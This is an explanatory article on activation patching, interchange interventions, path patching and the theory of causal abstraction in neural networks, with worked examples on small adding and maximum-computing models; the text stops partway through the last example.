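# Setting Several Internal Variables at Once: Activation Patching, Interchange Interventions and Causal Abstraction in Neural Networks

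## Neural networks as causal systems and how activation patching works

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces some of its intermediate values with those it computed on a different input, and checks whether the output changes. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Many experiments replace one part at a time. Replacing several in the same run, called a joint intervention, can support broader claims, up to the claim that the network as a whole carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers call this relation causal abstraction, and it holds when interventions on the algorithm and the corresponding interventions on the network have corresponding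 results.

### Inside a transformer

A neural network is a long calculation. Training fixes its weights, while its activations are the numbers, usually grouped into vectors, that it computes for each input. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal work on interpretability, uses "neuron" to mean a single entry in such a vector.

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a patching tool for non-experts. The transformer then turns each token into a vector and refines that vector through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position, as it changes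 from the first layer to the last, is called the residual stream.

Each layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information between positions, and in models that generate text a head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on one position at a time. Neither kind replaces the residual stream; each adds its output to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as

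$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is what attention adds and $m_i^{(l)}$ is what the MLP layer adds. After the last layer the network converts the final vector into a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 on which much of this literature runs its experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

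Because the contributions are added together, an experimenter can replace what one head contributes and leave every other contribution in place. For the same reason, information can always bypass the head, since what earlier layers wrote also reaches later layers without passing through it.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable that is not an input has a mechanism, which is a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables, called its parents. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a model that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, which are its inputs. The variable $S_1$ has the parents $x$ and $y$ and the mechanism $x+y$, the variable $w$ copies $z$, and the output is $S_1+w$. On the input (1, 2, 3), the model returns 6.

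An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the mechanism that normally determines it, and lets everything downstream recompute. Setting $S_1$ to 9 on the input (1, 2, 3) gives 9 + 3 = 12. The upstream variables $x$ and $y$ are still 1 and 2, although they do not add up to 9. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of these methods, calls this a hard intervention, as opposed to a soft one, which replaces the mechanism with another. On the interventionist account of causation, which Millière and Buckner (2024) apply to neural networks in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probabilities, while everything else stays fixed.

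A trained network fully satisfies the definition of a causal model. Its activations are the variables, the activations that feed into each one are its parents, and the arithmetic is the mechanism. An experimenter can measure every variable in the network and run it again on the same sentence under any intervention. A medical researcher, by contrast, has to worry about unmeasured variables and can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe networks as "completely closed and controlled systems".

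So the full causal model is available from the start, but it explains almost nothing. As Millière and Buckner point out, one could write a language model as an enormous composite function without learning why it behaves as it does in a particular case. Researchers want a much smaller model, with a handful of variables that a person can name, that still correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

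Overwriting an activation directly tests whether the network uses the information in it. An older approach only reads the activations, training a classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from them. A probe can succeed even when the network doesn't use that information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough decoder could recover the word from the ripples even though the pond does not use the word.

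### One patch, step by step

The standard illustration uses two landmarks. Zhang and Nanda (2023) present it as three runs in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

1. The clean run. The network processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right continuation is "Paris", and the experimenter saves its activations.
2. The corrupted run. The network processes "The Colosseum is in", and its continuation is "Rome".
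3. The patched run. The network processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but at one chosen component, say the output of one MLP layer at the last token of the landmark's name, the experimenter substitutes the value saved in the clean run. All later layers compute from there as usual.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) would call the Colosseum prompt the base input and the Eiffel Tower prompt the source input. If the patched run yields "Paris", the copied activation carried enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer. For example, Lincroft and colleagues copy the residual stream at layer 20 from the token "Tower" into the run on the Colosseum prompt, and the prediction switches from "Rome" to "Paris".

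Activation patching tests only the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English and ask where a landmark is, so a component that deals with either of those facts has nearly the same value in both runs, and patching it has little effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in their practical guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, that researchers can therefore choose what to investigate by choosing how the prompts differ. Using a source prompt in Italian locates where the network represents the language, while contrasting "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" locates the part that selects which attribute to retrieve.

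A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the network may hold a second copy of the same information, or that a backup component may take over once the first one changes. Lincroft and colleagues are therefore too quick to take such a result to mean that the relevant information sits elsewhere.

Usually the answer shifts partway and does not flip, so experimenters need a scale. The common choice is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda normalise it:

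$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

An effect of zero means the patch did nothing, and an effect of one means it fully restored the clean run's result. For example, if the difference is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is 4/8, or one half.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability because of the additive design described above. Each component adds something to the residual stream, and logits are close to a linear function of the final stream, so contributions come out in comparable units. With probabilities, adding 2 to a logit can produce a rise of one percentage point or of forty, depending on the starting value. The logit difference also ignores components that raise "Paris" and "Rome" equally, which is normally desirable. However, a patch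 that merely damages the network tends to lower the logit of the confident wrong answer, which improves the difference even though the patch supplies no information about Paris. Checking the two logits separately catches this.

### Noising, denoising and ablation

The patch above, which copies a clean activation into a corrupted run, is an example of denoising. Noising is the reverse experiment, which copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether they are necessary for it.

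Denoising and noising the same component can give different results. Suppose a component C feeds the output and depends on two earlier components, A and B, both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted one. If C needs both, denoising A alone has no effect because B is still off, whereas noising A alone breaks the behaviour. If either one is enough, denoising A alone restores the behaviour, whereas noising A alone has no effect because B is still on.

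| Circuit | Denoising one component at a time finds | Noising one component at a time finds |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C | A, B and C |
| C = A OR B | A, B and C | C |

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) report in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that noising is currently the default way to measure a component's importance in transformers. But noising one component can fail to reveal its importance when another component can do the same job alone. Denoising can instead miss the importance of earlier components. A late component's activation from a clean run already contains the results of the clean layers before it, so restoring that activation can restore the behaviour without showing how much the earlier components contributed.

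Ablation is a blunter method related to patching, in which the experimenter disables a component to see what stops working. Zero ablation replaces the component's activation with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for most activations. Resample ablation uses the activation from another input, and when that input is the corrupted prompt, this is the same as noising. Zero and mean ablation remove all the information in the component's activation, including what the two prompts share, and are more likely to put the network into a state that no real input produces.

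### Three routes to one operation

Researchers had been altering activations in smaller ways since about 2017. In 2020, two groups studying different questions each introduced the operation in its present form.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed a method from medical statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. Mediation analysis separates the direct effect from the indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators and gender bias as the outcome. In their example, the model gave "he" about 0.14 times the probability of "she" after "The nurse said that", and about 13.1 times after "The man said that". To find how much of this change passes through a given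 neuron, they ran the model on the nurse sentence but set that neuron to the value it takes in the sentence about the man.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, tested whether a network follows a particular algorithm. They trained BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two words (every elm is a tree, for example), and reverses that relation if the sentence contains "not". They replaced the vector at one location in BERT with the vector from another example, which they called an interchange intervention, and compared the new output with the algorithm's output after the same swap of its variable. They did this for every pair in a dataset of 2,678 examples,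 about seven million swaps. The network and the algorithm agreed on every swap within four subsets, the largest with 98 examples. By their calculation this is far beyond chance, but the subsets are a small part of the data. The 2021 paper with the adding model connected the method to a formal theory of abstraction.

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing in 2022 to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts. They created the corrupted run by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's name (the Space Needle, say) instead of using a second prompt, and then restored clean activations one at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. They took this as evidence that MLP layers in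 the middle of the network retrieve facts.

The results depend a good deal on the choice of corruption. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment with real prompts in place of noise, the clear peak around layer 16 was no longer prominent. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise pushes the network into unfamiliar states and disrupts its ordinary mechanisms, but they do not call the original result an illusion. Vaidvanathan and colleagues now treat activation patching, interchange intervention and causal tracing as names for one computation. Studies differ in where the replacement value comes from and what the experimenter compares the result with.

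### Why set several variables at once

The OR circuit illustrates one reason to change several components at once. When either of two components can produce a behaviour, noising each alone leaves the behaviour intact, so both must be noised in the same run to reveal their role. A behaviour can also depend on many components that are not redundant. In GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues had to change ten attention heads together to match the effect of changing all 144.

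Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that networks tend to represent a concept as a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. Patching a single neuron would then change only part of that representation.

An algorithm worth testing usually has more than one variable. Suppose the adding model runs on the base input (1, 2, 3), with $S_1$ set to 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), and $w$ set to 7, its value on (2, 2, 7). The model returns 16, and a network that implements it should also return 16 when the two matching locations receive their values from those two source inputs. Testing each location separately is not enough. If another route runs from the input to the output, as the residual stream ensures in a transformer, the network could give the right answer whenever only one location is changed but a wrong one when both are.

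## Setting several variables at once

In *Causal Abstraction*, a hard intervention can fix any finite set of variables, each at one value. Fixing $S_1$ at 9 and $w$ at 7 in the adding model is therefore a single hard intervention on two variables, and patching a single neuron is a hard intervention on one.

### Replacing a mechanism or editing it

A soft intervention replaces a variable's rule with a different one, so the variable can still respond to its parents. An interventional, a term from *Causal Abstraction*, edits the existing rule, so the new rule can depend on the old one.

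Suppose X is a digit from 0 to 9, and Y is true when X is greater than 5. A hard intervention could fix Y at true whatever X is. A soft intervention could replace Y's rule with "X is at most 5". An interventional could negate whatever Y's current rule returns. On the original model, this soft intervention and this interventional have the same result, because a digit that is not greater than 5 is at most 5. Applying the soft intervention a second time changes nothing, but applying the interventional a second time restores the original model.

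Work on neural networks uses all of these operations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives setting a neuron to zero as an example of a hard intervention, and replacing the computation of a group of units with an affine map (a weighted sum plus a constant) as an example of a soft one. The software library *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) can also multiply an activation by 0.3 or add a fixed vector to it. These are interventionals, because the result depends on what the network would otherwise have computed. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) calls the same operations parametric interventions.

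*Causal Abstraction* uses the wider definition because two concepts can share the same neurons. Replacing a neuron's whole mechanism overwrites its contribution to both concepts. An interventional can change one contribution and preserve the other because it starts from the value the neuron would have had without the intervention.

### Two rules for combining interventions

Hard interventions combine in a simple way. Write $x \circ y$ for doing $x$ and then $y$.

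- If $x$ and $y$ set different variables, the order does not matter: $x \circ y = y \circ x$.
- If they set the same variable, the later one wins: $x \circ y = y$.

Together these rules reduce any sequence of interventions to a standard form, which omits every intervention that a later one on the same variable overrides and lists the rest in some fixed order. Two sequences have the same effect exactly when they reduce to the same list. This is why we can speak of setting several variables "at once". The order of the interventions is the order in which the experimenter edits the model. The network still computes its layers in sequence, so a patch at layer 3 can affect layer 9 whichever edit the experimenter makes first.

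Soft interventions on individual variables obey both rules too, but interventionals often don't. For example, if an interventional flips a variable between 0 and 1, applying it twice restores the original value, so the second flip doesn't override the first.

Some families of interventionals, together with a way of combining them, have the same structure as the hard interventions on some set of variables. *Causal Abstraction* calls such a family an intervention algebra. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes the idea as modularity, meaning that an experimenter can perform one intervention without disturbing the results of others.

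A representation theorem shows that the two rules capture this structure completely. Any collection of elementary operations, sorted into groups, generates an intervention algebra if operations from different groups commute, the later of two operations from the same group overrides the earlier, and two combinations are equal only when that follows from these rules. Each group corresponds to a variable, and the operations in the group correspond to its values.

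The paper's example is fixing single digits of a whole number. If a mechanism $F$ returns a number whose digit in place $p$ is $d_p$, the interventional that changes this digit to $q$ is

$$F(v) \;\mapsto\; F(v) - d_p \cdot 10^p + q \cdot 10^p$$

Suppose the mechanism returns 472. Setting the units digit to 9 and the hundreds digit to 1 gives 179 in either order. Setting the units digit to 9 and then to 3 gives 473, the same result as setting it only to 3. The model has one variable, the number, but an experimenter can treat each of its digits as a separate variable.

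The rules fail when the targets overlap. For example, applying "make the last digit 5" and then "make the last two digits 00" to 472 gives 400, while the opposite order gives 405. Overlapping sets of neurons cause the same problem, and researchers avoid it by describing the activations in new coordinates that do not overlap, much as a number can be described by its separate digits.

But forming an intervention algebra is a weak requirement. Fixing the digits of the number in base 7 would also satisfy both rules, even if nothing downstream used base 7. *Causal Abstraction* therefore treats the usefulness of any way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

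### Where the copied values come from

An interchange intervention is a hard intervention whose values come from other runs of the same model. The general definition allows $k$ source inputs, $s_1, \dots, s_k$, and gives each one its own set of target variables, $\mathbf{X}_1, \dots, \mathbf{X}_k$:

$$\text{IntInv} = \bigcup_{j=1}^{k} \text{Proj}_{\mathbf{X}_j}\big(\text{Solve}(M_{s_j})\big)$$

$\text{Solve}(M_{s_j})$ is the full list of values the model computes on source $s_j$, and $\text{Proj}_{\mathbf{X}_j}$ keeps only the values of the variables in $\mathbf{X}_j$. The union combines these values from every source, and the experimenter then runs the model on the base input with the combined values fixed. The target sets must be disjoint because otherwise two sources could assign different values to the same variable.

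With one source and a large target set, the experimenter copies many activations that occurred together. Vig and colleagues did this when they changed ten attention heads using the sentence about the man. This can reveal redundant components, but it can be a weak test of whether a network implements an algorithm. If $S_1$ and $w$ in the adding model both take their values from (4, 5, 6), the output is 15, which is also what the model returns on (4, 5, 6) without an intervention. A network could pass this test just because the experimenter has copied everything that determines the output from one run to the other.

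Using several source inputs can combine internal values that may not occur together on any single input. Wu and colleagues give an example with GPT-2, using "The capital of Spain is" as the base input. They copy the layer-3 residual stream at "language" from "The language of Spain is" and at "Italy" from "The capital of Italy is", and insert these values at "capital" and "Spain" in the base run. If the model combines the two, it should continue as though the prompt had asked for the language of Italy, and "Italian" does appear among the five highest-scoring tokens. The example illustrates the operation, but it is weak evidence about GPT-2 because it uses only one prompt and "Italian" may not have ranked first.

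A recursive interchange intervention copies a value from a run that was itself under intervention. In the formula, the experimenter runs the model on $s_j$ with an earlier interchange intervention $i_j$ in force and records $\mathbf{X}_j$. Wu and colleagues build a second version of their example this way. They first copy "language" into another source run, so that this run should retrieve the language of Italy. They then copy the layer-10 vector at the end of that prompt into the run about the capital of Spain. "Italian" is again among the top five. This time the base run receives only one vector, because "language" and "Italy" were already combined in the source run.

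Published descriptions often don't distinguish these operations clearly. *Causal Abstraction* notes that some papers use "activation patching" for recursive interchange interventions, while others extend the term to ablation or to arbitrary changes to a hidden vector. To tell the operations apart, it helps to check how many source inputs an experiment used and whether any copied value came from a run that the experimenter had already altered. A recursive interchange intervention can copy a value that no input produces, whereas an ordinary one copies only values that some real input produces, although the combination may be new.

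### The three operations on one small model

A slightly longer adding model shows how the results differ. It takes four numbers and computes

$$S_1 = x + y, \qquad S_2 = S_1 + z, \qquad \text{out} = S_2 + w$$

The base input is (1, 2, 3, 4), which gives $S_1 = 3$, $S_2 = 6$ and an output of 10. Source $a$ is (10, 20, 30, 40), which gives $S_1 = 30$ and $S_2 = 60$. Source $b$ is (5, 5, 5, 5), which gives $S_1 = 10$ and $S_2 = 15$.

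| Intervention on the base run | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| $S_1$ from $a$ | 30 | 33 | 37 |
| $S_1$ and $S_2$ from $a$ | 30 | 60 | 64 |
| $S_1$ from $a$, $S_2$ from $b$ | 30 | 15 | 19 |
| $S_2$ from a run on $b$ in which $S_1$ came from $a$ | 3 | 35 | 39 |

When $S_1$ comes from $a$ and $S_2$ from $b$, the output is 15 + 4 = 19. Setting only $S_2$ from $b$ would also give 19. The patch to $S_1$ does not change the output because $S_1$ influences it only through $S_2$, which the experimenter has overwritten. The same is true when both values come from $a$.

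The recursive version keeps the contribution of $S_1$. The experimenter runs source $b$ with $S_1$ set to 30, its value on $a$, and the model computes $S_2$ = 30 + 5 = 35. Copying this value into $S_2$ in the base run gives 35 + 4 = 39. The output combines $x$ and $y$ from $a$, $z$ from $b$ and $w$ from the base input. $S_1$ is still 3 in the base run, but this has no effect because $S_2$ no longer depends on it.

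In a transformer, a later patch rarely blocks an earlier one so completely, because the earlier patch can usually still affect the output through the residual stream. Adding a direct route from $S_1$ to the output imitates this. If the output is $S_2 + w + 2S_1$, then setting $S_1$ from $a$ and $S_2$ from $b$ gives 15 + 4 + 60 = 79, whereas setting only $S_2$ from $b$ gives 25. Experimenters who set an early and a late component together therefore need to know which routes from the early component to the output bypass the late one.

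### Path patching

Path patching measures what one component contributes to another along a chosen route. It lets a change to the first component reach only selected receivers, whereas an ordinary patch affects everything downstream.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes a certain kind of sentence, introduced the procedure, in which the sender is an attention head.

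1. Run the base input and the source input, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the base input again with the sender set to its source value and the other attention heads frozen, meaning fixed at their base values. Record the value that each receiver would now compute.
3. Run the base input a last time with only the receivers set to the recorded values, and let everything after them recompute.

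Freezing a head at its base value has an effect even during a run on the base input, because the changed sender would otherwise alter the later heads that read from it. Freezing these heads removes every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. The study did not freeze the MLP layers, so routes through those stay open. Some later experiments freeze nothing, so their "path" covers every route between the two components.

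In the terms above, step 2 is an interchange intervention with two sources, since the sender's value comes from the source input and the frozen values come from the base input. Step 3 copies values that the network computed under that intervention, which makes a path patch a recursive interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* writes the two steps as

$$i_R = \text{IntInv}\big(M, \langle s, b\rangle, \langle \mathbf{H}, \mathbf{F}\setminus\{R\}\rangle\big)$$

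$$j = \text{RecIntInv}\big(M, \langle b, \dots, b\rangle, \langle R_1, \dots, R_k\rangle, \langle i_{R_1}, \dots, i_{R_k}\rangle\big)$$

where $s$ is the source input, $b$ the base input, $\mathbf{H}$ the senders, $\mathbf{F}$ the frozen variables and $R_1, \dots, R_k$ the receivers.

In the adding model with the extra route, for example, the output on the base input is 3 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 16, and setting $S_1$ to 30, its value on $a$, raises the output to 97. Freezing $S_2$ at 6 while $S_1$ is 30 isolates the direct route and gives 6 + 4 + 60 = 70. When $S_1$ is 30, $S_2$ is 33, and copying only that 33 into the base run isolates the route through $S_2$ and gives 33 + 4 + 6 = 43. The direct route therefore accounts for 54 of the 81-point rise and the route through $S_2$ for the other 27.

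Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that ordinary patching cannot tell apart. In the first, component A affects an output C only through B. In the second, A affects C directly, while B reads from A and strengthens or dampens the effect. A path patch from A straight to C can distinguish them because it has an effect only in the second.

An experimenter can also patch several paths at once. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) examines how attention in layer 10 affects the logits through that layer's MLP. This MLP affects the logits both directly and through the MLP in layer 11. Patching only one route would miss part of the effect, so the paper patches both.

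Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. They give every path its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its result to what it receives. Written out in full, the network computes

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

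There are four paths, so the input appears four times. When all four copies are the same, this is the original network. Changing only $x_3$ tests whether $f_1$ uses what $f_0$ computes. In their experiments, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues change every path that should not matter under a hypothesis and check that the output stays nearly the same. Interchange interventions normally change a part that should matter instead, and compare the new output with the predicted one.

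They also argue that all the unimportant paths should share one source input by default. Suppose three components compute the same function $f$ and a later component averages their outputs. With one source $c$, the average is $f(c)$, a value the later component could receive in normal use. With three sources, it is a mixture of three unrelated values. Sharing also preserves cancellation. If one path adds $x$ and another adds roughly $-x$, their sum stays near zero when both use the same source, but not when they use different ones.

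That argument is sound for showing that paths are unimportant, but not for testing an algorithm with several variables. Such a test must check what the hypothesis predicts when the variables take unrelated values, which requires separate sources.

The term "path patching" is now used loosely. *APP* (2025), which proposes a faster version, ranks path patching among the most widely used techniques for finding circuits, the subnetworks responsible for a behaviour. But *APP* describes it as replacing individual components of the clean run with their corrupted values, which on its own is ordinary noising.

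### How quickly the possibilities multiply

Suppose there are $N$ inputs and $m$ variables to test. The base can be any of the $N$ inputs, and each variable can either keep its computed value or take a value from any of $N$ sources. That makes

$$N(N+1)^m$$

possible interventions, so each extra variable multiplies the total by about $N$. *Causal Abstraction* works through a small case, a task with four inputs that can each be one of three shapes. The algorithm checks whether the first two shapes match, checks whether the last two match, and then compares the two answers. There are $3^4 = 81$ inputs. Setting one intermediate variable allows $81^2 = 6{,}561$ combinations of base and source, and setting both from separate sources allows $81^3 = 531{,}441$. The authors could check all of these by computer for a tiny network. With ten intermediate variables, the formula gives about $10^{21}$.

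Realistic datasets reach the limit much sooner. Geiger, Richardson and Potts needed seven million swaps for a single variable, and a second variable with its own source would have required about 19 billion.

An experimenter must also choose which components to set. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and nearly 800 trillion groups of ten. The model also has $26^{12}$ paths, or about $10^{17}$, before counting token positions. At each of its 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip attention, and then go through the MLP or skip it.

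The number of possible interventions grows fastest when they are recursive. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) derives an upper bound on this number. For each part of a layer that an experimenter can set, the number of choices is at most the number of inputs times the number of interventions available at the previous layer. With 81 inputs and two parts per layer, the bound is 6,561 at the first layer, about 280 billion at the second and about $5 \times 10^{26}$ at the third. Many of these interventions would copy identical values, so the number of distinct ones can be far smaller.

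These counts apply when the experimenter already knows which activations correspond to which variable. A post from the Stanford AI Lab calls the set of possible pairings "astronomically large", because a variable might correspond to part of a vector or to several vectors together. The researchers narrowed the search with probes and feature attribution, which estimates how much each activation contributes to the output, then ran interchange interventions on the most promising candidates.

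## When a high-level model counts as a description of a network

Pairing an algorithm's variables with parts of a network amounts to a hypothesis about that network. The theory of causal abstraction defines when that hypothesis is correct, given a low-level causal model $\mathcal{L}$ (here the network) and a high-level one $\mathcal{H}$ (here the algorithm).

### Two maps and one equation

The comparison needs two translations. The state map $\tau$ takes a complete state of the network, meaning the value of every activation, and returns a complete state of the algorithm. The intervention map $\omega$ takes an intervention on the network and returns an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm describes the network if

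$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \text{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every permitted intervention $i$. On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the final state. On the right, the experimenter translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same state.

The adding model computes $S_1 = x + y$ and $w = z$, and outputs $S_1 + w$. Suppose a network has one neuron $h = 2(x+y)$, another neuron $k = z$, and the output $h/2 + k$. The map $\tau$ halves $h$ to get $S_1$ and reads $w$ from $k$. On the input (1, 2, 3), setting $h$ to 18 makes the network return 12, and $\tau$ translates the network's state to $S_1 = 9$, $w = 3$ and an output of 12. The map $\omega$ translates the intervention into "set $S_1$ to 9", and the adding model ends in the same state when this is done on the same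 input.

Suppose the network computes $h$ but never uses it, and adds up the inputs in another way. It still gives the right answer on every input. But after the experimenter sets $h$ to 18, the network's state translates to $S_1 = 9$ with an output of 6, so the equation fails.

In this framework, choosing an input is an intervention that sets the input variables, so the equation also covers ordinary runs. If $\omega$ translated only the choice of input, the equation would require only that the algorithm's values be readable from the network's activations, which a perfect probe could establish. The equation is a stricter test when $\omega$ also translates interventions on internal variables.

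*Causal Abstraction* also requires $\omega$ to preserve order. If one intervention fixes everything that another fixes and more, its translation must include the other's translation. The translation of a joint intervention therefore contains the translations of its parts.

### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the equation in 2017 under the name exact transformation. In *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, Zhang (2024) recounts the medical puzzle that motivated them. Experiments seemed to show that higher total cholesterol could both raise and lower the risk of heart disease. Total cholesterol combines two types, LDL and HDL, which affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising the total depends on which type goes up. Raising LDL and raising HDL can translate to the same change in the total but have different results,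 so no model that contains only the total can satisfy the equation for both. The same problem can occur in a network when two activation patterns translate to one value in the algorithm but later layers respond to them differently.

Exact transformation leaves a lot of freedom in the choice of $\tau$ and of which interventions to permit. In 2019, Beckers and Halpern reduced this freedom with a series of stricter definitions, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* restates for neural networks. In these definitions, $\tau$ determines $\omega$. Applying $\tau$ to every network state in which an intervention holds gives a set of algorithm states. If these are exactly the states in which certain variables have certain values, $\omega$ translates the intervention into fixing those variables at those values. Otherwise the intervention has no translation.

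In the adding network, the states with $h = 18$ translate to exactly the states with $S_1 = 9$. If $S_1$ were instead the sum of two neurons that cannot go below zero, fixing one of them at 4 would guarantee only that $S_1$ is at least 4. No intervention on $S_1$ expresses that condition, so fixing that one neuron would have no translation.

An algorithm is a strong abstraction of a network when the equation holds and the permitted set contains every possible intervention on the algorithm, including those that fix several variables at once. With ten variables, there are 1,023 ways to choose which ones to fix, and for each choice, every combination of values needs a counterpart in the network that gives the same result.

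Even a strong abstraction can be uninformative, because each of the algorithm's variables might depend on neurons all over the network. A constructive abstraction prevents this by giving each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups, and computing the variable's value from that group alone. *Causal Abstraction* builds on this definition but allows some settings of a group to have no translation into a value of the variable, whereas Beckers and Halpern required every setting to have one.

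Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define a stricter, mechanism-level version of constructive abstraction. Constructive abstraction compares only the results of interventions, while their version also requires each mechanism of the algorithm to correspond to its own piece of the network. They don't yet know how often typical examples would satisfy it. In their view, the field has no consensus on which of these closely related notions suits which situation, so a claim that an algorithm "abstracts" a network is incomplete unless it specifies which one is meant.

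### What an alignment contains

An alignment makes the pairing explicit. It divides the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one group $\Pi_X$ for each high-level variable $X$, plus a leftover group for everything the algorithm ignores. For each $X$ it also supplies a function $\pi_X$ that converts the activations in the group into a value of $X$. The state map follows by applying these functions group by group:

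$$\tau(v) = \bigcup_X \pi_X\big(\text{Proj}_{\Pi_X}(v)\big)$$

The intervention map works the same way, but it is defined only for interventions that set either all or none of the activations in each group.

*Causal Abstraction* proves that every alignment is a combination of three operations, applied in this order:

- **Dropping variables** (marginalization) removes the leftover group. If a dropped variable carried an effect from its parents to its children, the new model links them directly.
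- **Merging variables** turns each group into a single variable whose value is the whole list of activations.
- **Merging values** treats different lists as the same value.

Merging values has a counterpart in the philosophy of causation. The paper borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecks at a target because the target is crimson, since the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet one. The right variable has the same value, "red", for both shades.

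Merging can also go too far and give interventions with different effects the same translation, as in the cholesterol example. An earlier version of *Causal Abstraction* describes a model with two variables, where $X$ is 0 or 1 and $Y = X + 2$. If we merge both values of $X$ into one, setting $X$ to 0 and setting it to 1 have the same translation, even though the first gives $Y = 2$ and the second gives $Y = 3$.

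The researcher chooses how much detail to discard. The paper applies the three operations to bubble sort, an algorithm that sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Dropping the individual comparisons leaves a model of the list after each pass. Merging all the passes for each position, and then keeping only each position's final value, leaves a model that just turns unsorted lists into sorted ones. Any other correct sorting algorithm would fit that last model equally well, so an abstraction can be exact and still not answer the researcher's question.

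When concepts share neurons, researchers satisfy the rule against overlapping groups by aligning the algorithm with transformed activations. A rotation is one such transformation, and it loses no information because it can be undone. The transformations must be limited in some way, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves, under fairly weak assumptions, that allowing arbitrary invertible functions makes the abstraction relation trivial.

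### A network that computes a maximum

*Causal Abstraction* illustrates the three operations with a small network that returns the larger of two positive numbers. Its three neurons use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad y_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

$$\text{out} = \tfrac{1}{2}(y_1 + y_2 + y_3)$$

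The neuron $y_3$ holds the sum of the two inputs. One of $y_1$ and $y_2$ holds the absolute difference between the inputs, and the other is zero. The sum plus the absolute difference is twice the larger input. For example, the input (7, 4) gives $y_1 = 3$, $y_2 = 0$ and $y_3 = 11$, which add up to 14, and half of 14 is 7.

1. Drop $y_3$. The output now reads the inputs directly, as $\frac{1}{2}(y_1 + y_2 + x_1 + x_2)$.
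2. Merge $y_1$ and $y_2$ into one variable $Y^*$, whose value is a pair such as (3, 0).
3. Merge the values of $Y^*$, so that every pair with $y_1 > 0$ becomes 1 and every other pair becomes 0. (The paper prints the condition as $y_1 \geq 0$, but every ReLU output satisfies that.)

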